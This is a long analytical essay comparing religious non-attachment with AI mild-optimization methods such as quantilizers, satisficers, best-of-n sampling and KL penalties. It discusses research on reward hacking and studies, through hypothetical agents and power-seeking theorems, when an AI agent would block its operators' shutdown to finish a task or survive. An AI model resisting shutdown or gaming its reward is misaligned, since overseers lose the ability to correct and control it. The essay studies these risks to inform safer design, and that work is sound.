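Developers of language models already use a close relative of quantilization, called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same prompt. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that developers use such methods widely in the later stages of training leading models.

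Best-of-n can select an answer only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts. The probability of that is at most n times the answer's probability in a single attempt, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

The two methods still choose differently. In the thousand-plan example, best-of-10 picks the harmful plan just under 1% of the time and averages a score of about 0.91. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it exactly 1% of the time and averages 0.95, a higher score at almost the same risk, as expected from Taylor's proof. With n = 1,000, best-of-n picks the harmful plan only 63% of the time, because the plan often isn't in the sample, while a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always picks it.

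Best-of-n usually compares complete answers, which avoids the problem of the program typed one character at a time. But the limit can still multiply over repeated training. Three rounds of training a model to reproduce its own best-of-10 answers could make some answers 1,000 times as likely as at the start. The trusted source is also only the original model, which may produce harmful answers much more often than a careful person would.

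### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Another common method is to train the model for a high reward while penalizing it for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages this over the answers the new model gives. Training then aims to maximize

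average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model and r(y) is its reward.

Under this rule, an answer's probability depends on the size of its reward as well as its rank. Suppose a designer applies the penalty to the thousand plans with λ = 0.1. The harmful plan then has a probability of about 1%, the same as with a quantilizer at q = 0.1. If an error in the reward model gives that plan a score of 2 instead of 1, its probability under the KL penalty rises to more than 99%. Its probability stays at 1% under the quantilizer and just below 1% under best-of-10, because the plan was already ranked first.

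Huang and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can let an answer's probability grow exponentially with the highest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, a rare answer could become about 22,000 times as likely. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares the increases and so penalizes very large ones much more heavily. This limits the increase to a factor of roughly the highest reward divided by λ, about 10 here. A quantilizer guarantees a similar limit.

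A KL divergence is an average, so it can also hide a large change in the probability of a single answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a result that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites from earlier work. For n = 1,000, this is about 5.9. Another way of choosing with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 47%, whereas best-of-1,000 could raise it to at most 0.1%. Developers who measure only KL divergence would see no difference between the two.

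Converting the rewards to ranks removes most of this difference. An error that doubles the top score then changes nothing, because the answer's rank stays the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be after such a conversion. Under this assumption, a variant that takes the best of a random number of answers comes very close to the ideal solution under a KL penalty.

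### Evidence on over-optimization

Limiting how likely an answer can become doesn't ensure that the chosen answers are good. In over-optimization, or reward hacking, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. When there are more answers to choose from, the top-scoring one is more likely to be overrated.

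They proved that, as n grows, the true quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the harmful case, it rises to a peak and then declines. Their method, HedgeTune, can prevent the decline by finding the peak, but it needs some answers whose true quality is already known, so it is more practical for arithmetic than for advice whose effects take years to appear.

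Huang and colleagues proved that the loss from over-optimization can grow with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of answers can double the loss. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems with 8,192 answers to choose from. When the reward model was small and weak, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With a larger and better reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%.

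The quality of the reward model thus mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The comparison also somewhat favored the chi-squared method, because the researchers picked its best penalty strength but held n fixed at a value so high that an answer could become 8,192 times as likely. Few developers would expect such a loose limit to give much protection.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most reward any method could gain for a given KL divergence. In tests on summarizing posts and answering safely, best-of-n came close to this limit for every n they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two widely used training methods with a KL penalty, gained much less reward for the same divergence. The tests measured reward with the same reward models that the methods were optimizing, so they show how efficiently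 each method gained reward but not whether the answers were really better.

In their theory of over-optimization, the loss caused by an error in the reward model depends on the exponential of that error divided by λ, so weakening the penalty can make a small error cause a very large loss. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the loss, but the proof assumes that their errors cancel out on average, and reward models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

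A more recent approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers before choosing the best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested it with up to 512 answers from a language model with three billion parameters. Quality declined less than with the chi-squared method and two other variants of best-of-n, one of which used a random number of answers. Combining the approach with those methods made little further difference. Like a quantilizer, it guards against unfamiliar answers, but it sets no fixed limit on how likely one can become.

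Better reward models would help too, but perhaps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach changed as the reward model was trained on more comparisons between answers. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies that quantity by only about 1.4. The models had 0.6 billion parameters, so the exact rate may not hold for the largest models.

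## Where non-attachment and mild optimization match and where they differ

The religious teachings and the AI proposals look alike because both seem to make results matter less. As an argument, the likeness goes like this:

1. Non-attachment loosens the hold that results have on a person's choices.
2. Mild optimization loosens the hold that results have on an agent's choices.
3. Therefore each can serve as a model of the other.

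People can be attached to results in different ways. One person worries about whether a plan will succeed, another wants the credit for it, and another calmly picks whatever will make it succeed. The argument's premises could both be true but refer to different kinds of attachment, and then the conclusion wouldn't follow. If it did follow, designers of AI agents could borrow from a long tradition of advice on acting without grasping, and the formula for a quantilizer would describe exactly what Krishna wanted from Arjuna.

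### Five ties between an agent and a result

An agent's connection to a result has at least five parts:

- how it feels about the result, such as craving it or suffering if it fails
- whether it lays claim to the result, as a benefit it is owed or an achievement to its credit
- the standard by which it judges actions, which may be what they bring about or what kind of actions they are
- the threshold at which a result counts as good enough, if there is one
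- the intensity of its search, meaning how far it looks for better actions and how strongly it favors the best ones

The table shows which of these each approach changes.

| Approach | Feeling | Claim | Standard | Threshold | Intensity of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita: giving up distress | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gita: giving up claims to benefit | Often | Yes | In part, since personal benefit stops counting | No | No |
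| Gita: choosing by duty | Often | Yes | Yes, the kind of act decides | No | In part, since duty narrows the options |
| Buddhist non-grasping | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only where straining backfires |
| Satisficing | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the agent stops at the first acceptable option |
| Quantilization | No | No | In part, since a trusted source's habits also count | Yes, the top fraction q | Yes |

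The religious teachings mostly change feelings and claims, while the AI proposals mostly change thresholds and search. None of the teachings sets a level at which a result is good enough, and satisficing and quantilization work the same way whether or not the agent feels anything. The two groups are most similar in the column for the standard, where the duty reading of the Gita makes the largest change.

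The first premise is still plausible for people, because feelings affect how they choose. Gandhi's introduction to the poem, printed in Desai's *The Gita according to Gandhi*, describes how someone who is always brooding over results loses nerve, grows impatient and angry, jumps from one action to another and finally gives up all scruples. If Gandhi was right, a person who stops craving a result will often pursue it less ruthlessly. But this is a claim about human psychology, and a quantilizer is mild because of the formula it uses to choose actions. Calming it, if that is even possible, would not change how mild it is.

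Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal to build emptiness into AI systems is hard to place in the table because it changes how firmly a system holds its goal. The proposal uses active inference, a theory in which an agent has prior expectations about the world and its own actions. Goals are among these expectations, and the agent acts to make them come true. Laukkonen and colleagues raise the prior probability p(s) of each state s to a power α, and a lower α makes the system rely less on its priors. For example, if the system gives one state a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. With α = 0.5, they fall to 3 to 1, or 75% against 25%.

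This would make the system quicker to change its mind, but it might not make its optimization any milder. In such a model, the logarithm of a preferred outcome's probability works as a score, and raising the probability to the power α multiplies the score by α. If the agent takes the plan with the highest expected score, halving every score doesn't change which plan it takes. Holding the goal more lightly changes the choice only if something else competes with the goal, such as new evidence or a second goal. Laukkonen and colleagues expect emptiness to prevent runaway optimization because the system never treats any goal as absolute. That may help when the system has reason to doubt its goal, but a system with no such reason could hold the goal lightly and still pursue it to the extreme.

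### Four test cases

Arjuna is the clearest example of someone who becomes less attached without becoming milder. By the end of the poem he is no longer distressed, and he fights with all his skill. Satisficing and quantilization would both hold him back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, rejects both methods for roughly this reason. According to the report, they limit all of an agent's planning and execution, and the added safety is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance.

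To see how large the loss could be, suppose that 2% of ordinary warriors' shots at a distant target would hit it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that knew exactly which shots would hit would pick at random from the best 10%, so it would hit the target only 20% of the time. Arjuna can hit it much more often, and Krishna never asks him to shoot less accurately.

The bodhisattva of the Diamond Sutra lets go of self and of credit, but the vow to free every living being has no threshold. A satisficer with the same goal could never stop, and a maximizer would always have a reason to do more. The same combination appears in AI research, where Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to have "boundless care" for all beings as well as an understanding of emptiness. Emptiness might keep such a system from becoming dogmatic about how to help, but it wouldn't set a point at which the system had done enough.

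A maximizer can feel nothing about results and still push for the best one. An ordinary chess program plays the move it rates highest without hoping to win. Taylor's paper on quantilizers gives a more worrying example. Its abstract, which MIRI quotes, describes a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The agent disregards the crash because its utility function doesn't include one, not because it is greedy.

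People can similarly be calm without changing their plans. Mahadev Desai, Gandhi's secretary and translator, compares Arjuna's turmoil with that of characters in Shakespeare, including Brutus. After sleepless nights, Brutus decides to kill Caesar for the general good, and he tells the other conspirators to do it boldly but not wrathfully.

Some accounts of nishkama karma even describe the ideal person as a maximizer. Lehtonen's *Niṣkāmakarma* (2019) applies the teaching to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two accomplices decide separately whether to confess. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets three years. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

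Lehtonen thinks people who follow the Gita would stay silent. They would be what the philosopher David Gauthier called constrained maximizers, people who hold back from pursuing their own advantage in order to cooperate. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only with others like themselves, but Lehtonen thinks followers of the Gita should cooperate even with people who will take advantage of them. On this account, they try to maximize the common good instead of their own benefit. That is very unselfish, but AI safety researchers worry about a machine that maximizes the common good as someone has defined it.

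An anxious satisficer has the opposite combination, a modest goal and an intense craving for it. For example, a student might need 50 points to pass an exam. She would stop studying if she knew she had 50, but she can't sleep for fear of getting 49. If she became desperate she might cheat, so a low threshold doesn't guarantee modest behavior.

The learning program in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* feels no fear, but it keeps switching between actions when its aspiration level is out of reach, much as Gandhi's anxious person jumps from one action to another. Lowering the level would stop the program's switching, whereas the student might still be frightened if the pass mark fell to 40.

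Calm and mildness can therefore each occur without the other. Arjuna, the bodhisattva and the chess program have calm without mildness, while the student is mild, at least in what she wants, but not calm. The two may still tend to occur together in people, as Gandhi believed, but a designer can't assume that building one into a system will produce the other.

### A wish that ends on arrival

The comparison holds up better for stopping. Unnabha wanted to walk to the park, and the wish ended when he got there. A satisficer that searches for an acceptable option likewise stops when it finds one, without anyone having to restrain it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* describes satisficing in almost these terms. The agent aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, and its behavior changes once it is inside that range. The paper denies that satisficing is merely a way to approximate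 the best result with less effort. Similarly, Unnabha stopped at the park because he had wanted to go there, not because he was too tired to walk further.

The match depends on the type of satisficer. Unnabha is satisfied once he arrives at the park, but an agent with a capped utility would stay at the gate checking the map, because it could always become a little more certain that it had arrived.

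The two ideas also differ in what happens after the agent stops. A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine what the agent will want afterward. The agent may receive a new task at once and start again, while an arahant's craving has gone for good. Satisficing is therefore much more like a single errand, such as the walk, than like the liberation that Ananda uses the walk to explain.

### Duty attached to a role

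The Gita's idea of svadharma, a person's own duty, resembles a quantilizer's base distribution. Arjuna should do what a warrior does, and a quantilizer working as a clerk should choose among the things clerks do. In both cases the role rules out most possible actions, however good their results might be.

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has already applied the idea of role duty to AI alignment in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023). Varshney distinguishes two kinds of dharma, or right conduct. Common dharma (*sadharana-dharma*) applies to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. Particular dharma (*vishesha-dharma*) depends on a person's station, skills, relationships and circumstances. For example, a soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in honesty and still lie to a patient to prevent a shock.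 Varshney prefers the term *vishesha-dharma* to *svadharma* ("own duty") partly because saying that an AI system has its "own" duty would make the system sound too much like a person.

Varshney objects that AI companies train their models on one set of values and treat it as right everywhere. Varshney's alternative would let communities adapt an openly available language model to their own values using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers to add to the model's existing ones and costs far less than retraining the whole model. A library would store many of these adapters. A controller would choose one or more of them based on the situation and the user's request, and would learn from experience which ones to use. The same model could follow one code of conduct in a clinic and another in a school. When Varshney wrote, researchers had tested this type of controller in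 earlier AI work, but not with language models.

Varshney's system changes which conduct counts as right but doesn't specify how hard the model should pursue a goal, so it isn't quantilization. But both involve learning from examples. According to Varshney, Hindus have traditionally taught particular duties through stories in the epics rather than through commandments. A father and son with a dilemma would look for a father and son in the epics who faced a similar one. Carey likewise assumes that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, as long as the demonstrations show them.

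*ArGen* (2025) instead tries to turn dharma and *ahimsa* (non-violence) into rules that a computer can read. It warns that any such translation is reductive, since people have debated these concepts for millennia, and presents its version as only one interpretation. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, but they don't show a reader how circumstances matter, which is what Varshney values in the stories. Varshney admits, however, that his approach would be hard to test, because existing benchmarks cover general harms such as hate speech and not harms specific to one setting.

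The main difference between a role duty and a base distribution is that a duty is about what someone in the role should do, while a base distribution records what people in the role actually do, or what a model predicts they would do. Suppose 1% of clerks who discover a fraud report it. If reporting is a clerk's duty, a dutiful clerk always reports. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 reports at most 10% of the time, even if reporting has the highest expected utility. But if padding expenses has high expected utility and at least 10% of clerks do it, the same quantilizer may do it every time.

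*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, asks where trusted distributions come from and leaves the question open. In the Gita, duties come from birth, scripture and stage of life, but many readers reject that answer. Varshney discusses critics who think Hindu moral philosophy is too closely tied to caste and the subordination of women to be worth using, and others who reply that people can separate it from both. If they can, something other than birth has to assign the roles. An AI system's role would presumably come from whoever deploys it, which avoids the injustice of caste but gives that person a lot of power over what counts as the system's duty.

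Another difference is that a quantilizer draws its action at random, which has no counterpart in the Gita. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. Krishna, by contrast, tells Arjuna to perform a specific act, fighting. Lehtonen's 2019 paper considers whether someone without desires might leave a decision to chance, but rejects the idea because the Gita tells people to do their duty. Chance would also produce a worse result in the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners tossed a coin, they would serve an average of three years between them, compared with two if both stayed silent. A quantilizer does better than a coin toss because it ranks the actions before it draws.

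Duties also come with a reason to keep them, since Krishna tells people not to exchange their own for someone else's. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds another agent. A good base distribution makes a quantilizer unlikely to hand over to a maximizer, but only because people rarely build maximizers. If building powerful AI agents became an ordinary part of the job, the base distribution would no longer make that unlikely, but a duty not to build them would still apply.

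### Choosing an act for its own sake

The duty reading of the Gita comes closest to act-based choice. In *Talks on the Gita*, Vinoba Bhave, a follower of Gandhi, explained the idea with two farmers. One farms in order to eat. The other farms because it is his duty, and eats so that he can farm. They may plow the same field in the same way, and an observer might see no difference between them.

If the first farmer could get food more easily another way, such as by stealing it, his goal would give him no reason to keep farming, while the second farmer would continue. One can run the same test on an AI agent by changing only how much it values each outcome. If its choices follow the new values, its way of choosing is retargetable.

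Quantilizers fail this test as clearly as maximizers do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines both in terms of a replaceable utility function. Changing that function changes which options a quantilizer ranks highest. The base distribution limits how much its choices can change, but within that limit they depend on outcomes. Satisficers' choices also depend on outcomes, since a new utility function changes which options are good enough.

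Heitzig and colleagues' aspiration-based agents are a harder case because they are meant to avoid using a utility function altogether. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* criticizes quantilization for still relying on one. But the resulting agents still aim at a target for the total of some quantity, such as the number of apples bought, so changing the target would change what they do. Removing the utility function removes the pressure to maximize, but it doesn't make the agents' choices act-based.

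Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favors a training method that comes closer to non-attachment. In myopic optimization with approval feedback, an overseer judges each of the agent's steps, and training ignores what happens beyond a short time horizon. According to the report, this can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. Its example is test-driven development, in which a programmer writes tests first and then the code that must pass them. An agent rewarded only when the code passes has a reason to write easy tests. That reason disappears if an overseer rates the tests on their own merits and the agent gets no extra credit for them when the code later passes.

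The agent then learns to write a good test because that is the right thing to do at that point, much as a warrior or a farmer does the work that belongs to him. But the overseer may approve of a step because of where it is likely to lead, so expected results still influence the agent through the overseer's judgment. As in Majithia's reading of the Gita, someone still has to think about consequences, but the one who acts doesn't base choices on them.

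Act-based choice lets anyone who can rewrite the duties redirect the agent, as the careers of soldiers such as Sugimoto suggest. The duties also have to specify acts, such as "write the report carefully." An agent that strictly followed a duty to bring about an outcome, such as "make sure the report arrives," could end up behaving like a maximizer.

The duty reading may be closer to a purely act-based agent than to a mild optimizer. A mild optimizer has a goal and limits how hard it pursues it, while a purely act-based agent may have no score to hold back from maximizing and may do its duty with complete thoroughness. The first premise is true of the duty reading because that reading replaces the standard for choosing. The second is true of satisficers and quantilizers because they keep the standard but apply it less strictly. The Gita's idea of duty is a better model for a safe agent than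 its idea of calm.

### Indifference and side effects

An agent that doesn't care about results might also not care about the damage it does. In his 2019 paper, Lehtonen lists negligence, impassiveness and too much relaxation among the risks of acting without desire. In his later paper on the Gita, he returns to von Wright's example of opening a window, which may let in a fly along with fresh air. Someone who thinks only about opening the window well won't notice the fly. A fly does little harm, but a stock-trading agent that focused just as narrowly on placing its orders correctly could help cause a crash.

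Defenders of the Gita reply that a person can pay attention to consequences without craving them. Lehtonen insists that "desireless" doesn't mean indifferent or purposeless, and that concentrating on an action doesn't necessarily stop someone from considering its consequences. Gandhi goes further and blames attachment for carelessness, arguing that people who brood over results lose their scruples. A surgeon, for example, watches closely for bleeding and responds at once, and she may do both better if she isn't thinking about her reputation or terrified of losing the patient.

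The reply is convincing for the readings on which Arjuna gives up distress or any claim to benefit. The surgeon can lose her fear and still attend to the patient, because her attention doesn't depend on it. The reply is less convincing for the strict duty reading, on which consequences don't decide what to do. A person who follows that reading will avoid side effects only if avoiding them is part of the duty, as it is in most professions. A surgeon's duty is to care for the patient, not merely to make the correct incisions, and common dharma adds a general duty not to harm living beings.

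The reply is weaker for machines, because it depends on concern for others remaining once craving is gone, as it usually does in humans. The stock-trading maximizer never had concern or craving, so removing craving would leave it just as dangerous. Its designers would have to add the concern by penalizing market crashes, giving the agent a duty to avoid them, or having it choose among trades that careful human traders would make. A quantilizer uses the last method. It has no more regard for the market than the maximizer had, and it avoids crashes only to the extent that the human traders it is modeled on do.

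## Whether letting go of results weakens the reason to resist shutdown

At noon the office agent can let its operators switch it off, which it values at 0.60, or block them and finish the report, which it values at 0.90. These figures are for a maximizer that places no value on its own survival. Agents with other decision rules or goals may respond differently.

### Five agents at noon

The table compares five kinds of agent, with variants of three of them.

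| Agent | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that values its survival at 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Blocks |
| The same maximizer without that value | 0.60 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Either |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Blocks at most 1% of the time |
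| Act-based agent whose role includes stopping when told | Not compared | Not compared | Stops |
| Act-based agent with a duty to finish at any cost | Not compared | Not compared | Blocks |
| Agent that values its survival at 0.20 and the report at nothing | 0 | 0.15 | Blocks |

The maximizer that values its survival gains 0.50 by blocking the shutdown. If its designers detach it from self by removing that value, as Mao's proposal would, it still gains 0.30 by blocking, so it still blocks.

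Making the agent calm about the report, or denying it credit, would leave these figures unchanged. Loosening its attachment to the report would change its decision only if designers changed how much it values the report or how it chooses.

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 finds both options acceptable, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid blocking the shutdown. If it picks at random among acceptable plans, it blocks half the time when there is one plan of each kind, and 90% of the time when it can think of nine ways to block and only one way to allow the shutdown. A designer could add a tie-breaking rule that makes the agent stop whenever stopping is acceptable. Even with this rule, the agent accepts shutdown only when its task will go well enough without it. With a threshold of 0.8, it would still block, because only blocking is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block if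 the colleague fell ill and the chance of delivery without the agent dropped to 0.40.

For the quantilizer, suppose that when a manager tells office workers to stop at noon, one in 10,000 keeps working. With q = 0.01, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it is among these workers, so the agent blocks shutdown at most 1% of the time. Its average utility is then about 0.603, hardly better than always stopping, so it gives up most of what it could gain. The risk of blocking still adds up over many shutdowns. With q = 0.0001, the agent could block every time.

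The one-in-10,000 figure depends on which human situation the designers treat as equivalent to a shutdown. People rarely resist when a manager sends them home early, but they often do when someone tries to kill them. If the base distribution came from people fighting for their lives, or from a model trained on stories about them, blocking shutdown might be common.

An act-based agent decides by its role rather than by comparing 0.60 with 0.90. If its role includes stopping when told, it would stop even if the report were worth ten times as much. If its duty is to finish the report at any cost, it blocks the shutdown, because a duty to bring about an outcome has the same effect here as wanting the outcome. Duty can work against stopping in the Gita too, where Arjuna wants to stop and Krishna appeals to duty to keep him fighting. A warrior whose duty included obeying a ceasefire would stop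 fighting when ordered to.

The last agent in the table doesn't value the report, but it still gains 0.15 by blocking the shutdown, because it values its survival at 0.20 and loses 0.05 by blocking. So letting go of results isn't enough either if the agent is still attached to itself. An agent that valued neither the report nor its survival would allow the shutdown, since it would lose 0.05 by blocking, but it would also have no reason to write the report. The act-based agent avoids this problem because its role can include both writing the report and stopping when told.

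An attachment to results can also grow into an attachment to staying on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a learning agent might come to value staying on for its own sake. If its users want it to shut down, steps toward shutting down are useful. If the agent confuses usefulness with value, like the traveler in the Buddhist parable who still carries his raft on his head after crossing the river, it will collect a little reward for each step. It may therefore stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

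### Why most goal settings favor survival

The office example has one goal and two options, so it can't show how common a reason to resist might be. The AI researchers Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli studied that question more generally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and proved a theorem that covers satisficers and some quantilizers as well as maximizers.

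They explain it with a choice from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Two of the three outcomes therefore require him to stay alive. The table covers every way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random if more than one qualifies.

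| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Even chance |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Even chance |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Even chance |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | Even chance |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | Survives |

The maximizer survives under four of the six settings and dies under two, though survival is not itself a goal in any of them. It survives more often because more of its possible goals can be achieved only if Pac-Man is alive.

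The satisficer is certain to survive under two of the six settings and has an even chance under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the settings strictly favor survival under each of the rules they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer show only two of the six doing so. Their theorem still holds because it leaves out ties and compares the two settings that favor survival with the zero that favor death.

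Averaged over the six settings, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer, so lowering the threshold doesn't make the agent less likely to survive overall. Any rule that always picks an outcome and depends only on the utilities gives the same average, because rearranging the utilities puts each outcome in every position equally often. Even an agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest utility would survive in four of the six settings. A quantilizer whose base distribution gives the three outcomes equal probability also follows such a rule. It matches the maximizer in the table when q = 1/3 and the satisficer when q = 2/3.

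The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes. Let A contain the outcomes that follow if the agent dies or shuts down, and B the outcomes that require it to stay on. Suppose B contains n copies of A, which means roughly that one can exchange the outcomes in A with those in n separate parts of B and leave everything else in place. Then, for every goal setting, the number of its rearrangements that favor each set satisfies

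number favoring B ≥ n × number favoring A.

If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of 50, at least 50 times as many rearrangements of the agent's goal settings favor staying on as favor shutdown. The proof applies even if the agent doesn't maximize anything, as long as its way of choosing is retargetable, meaning that each goal setting that favors shutdown has 50 different rearrangements that favor staying on. Any way of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities meets this condition.

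### What "most" counts

In the theorem, "most" refers to the possible rearrangements of a goal, not to the agents that people have built or are likely to build. The theorem doesn't estimate how probable any particular goal is. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, so a setting under which an agent stays on 51% of the time counts as much as one under which it always stays on.

The result also depends on how one lists the outcomes. Pac-Man's death ends the game, so it makes sense to count it as a single outcome. But an office keeps running after an AI agent that works there is switched off. A colleague may finish the report, and the operators may repair the agent, replace it or use its computer for something else. If one counts these as separate outcomes, shutdown may lead to as many outcomes as staying on does.

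Thorstad makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and others, which covered only maximizers. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless in its own memory, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there would serve most goals best. Designers could then remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland.

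That seems too easy, because an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and treat them much like one state. But then we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relies on that count.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to what the theorem implies about mild optimization. However one lists the outcomes, a satisficer's chance of choosing shutdown, averaged over all rearrangements, is the same as a maximizer's, provided some outcome always meets the satisficer's threshold. So aiming lower is not enough by itself to make an agent accept shutdown.

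### Ordinary conduct and the value of actions

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose way of choosing isn't retargetable. A trivial example is a Pac-Man who always walks into the ghost, whatever his goal. A more useful one is a system that imitates people. It is biased toward ordinary conduct, and giving it a different utility function doesn't redirect it, because it doesn't use one to choose.

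A quantilizer shares some of this bias if its base distribution comes from people. Suppose people stop when told to in 98% of cases and carry on toward each of two other outcomes in 1%. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer based on them carries on at most 4% of the time, however it ranks the three outcomes. If the outcomes had equal probability in the base distribution, four of the six possible rankings would make it more likely to carry on than to stop. The theorem covers only this equal-probability case. A quantilizer therefore accepts shutdown because the people it is based on usually stop when told, not because it chooses at random.

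An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early learning program called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no reward for treasure elsewhere could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later program, was much better at exploring and so easier to redirect toward distant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable in general, so this protection should weaken as agents improve.

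Another exception is an agent that is retargetable over actions rather than final outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that cares about outcomes will climb down under most goal settings, because most later outcomes require it to be alive. But an agent that values the five actions themselves will usually die, because most settings give the highest value to an action other than moving down.

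Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish acting at random from choosing an outcome at random. Turning a steering wheel randomly is very different from driving to a randomly chosen destination, which requires the driver to stay on the road.

They describe retargetability over actions as less concerning but also less practically useful. It is less concerning because the agent doesn't need to survive to get what it values. It is presumably less useful because people usually want an agent to achieve a result and may not know which actions will produce it.

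The Gita's advice to care about action and not its fruits is close to this exception. A person who followed verse 2.47 strictly would value an action for what it is and have no reason to stay alive for the sake of later results. But in the theorem, any action might have the highest value, whereas Krishna thinks Arjuna's role already determines what he should do. The Gita's version is more practical because a role can direct an agent toward useful actions, but what the agent does, including whether it resists shutdown, then depends on what the role includes.

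Whether the agent resists also depends on how shutdown works. If operators can cut the power unless the agent disables a program, blocking them is one unusual action among many, and an agent that values actions for themselves will rarely happen to prefer it. If the agent has to run a command to shut itself down, stopping is the unusual action, and the agent will usually do something else. A designer who relies on act-based choice should therefore make shutdown happen by default, or make stopping when told an explicit part of the agent's role.

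### Thorstad on means that agents don't pursue

The theorem concerns which options a way of choosing tends to favor. Thorstad argues that predicting what agents will do takes much more. Bostrom inferred that many agents are likely to pursue certain means because they are useful for many goals, but this inference can fail. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Thorstad accepts that the money would help with many personal goals, but the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

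The office agent lacks such scruples because its utility function includes only the report and a penalty for blocking the shutdown. If it also valued its operators' trust and would lose more than 0.30 by betraying it, it would allow the shutdown, even as a maximizer. The example shows the effect of a single goal when nothing competes with it. Letting go of results is therefore not the only way to remove resistance, since an agent can care a lot about its task but even more about something else.

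Thorstad mainly addresses arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity. These arguments require agents to pursue power to an extreme degree, and a theorem about avoiding shutdown covers only a small part of that. This gap matters less here, because this section is about shutdown. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in the argument about shutdown too. The claim that AI systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down requires evidence that agents are likely to resist in the particular situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that blocks a noon shutdown to finish a report might still allow one if it knew that lives were at stake.

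Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent's motives by rearranging its values. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Upbringing and moral learning made the actual values far more likely than the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more wicked rearrangements without making any of them more likely.

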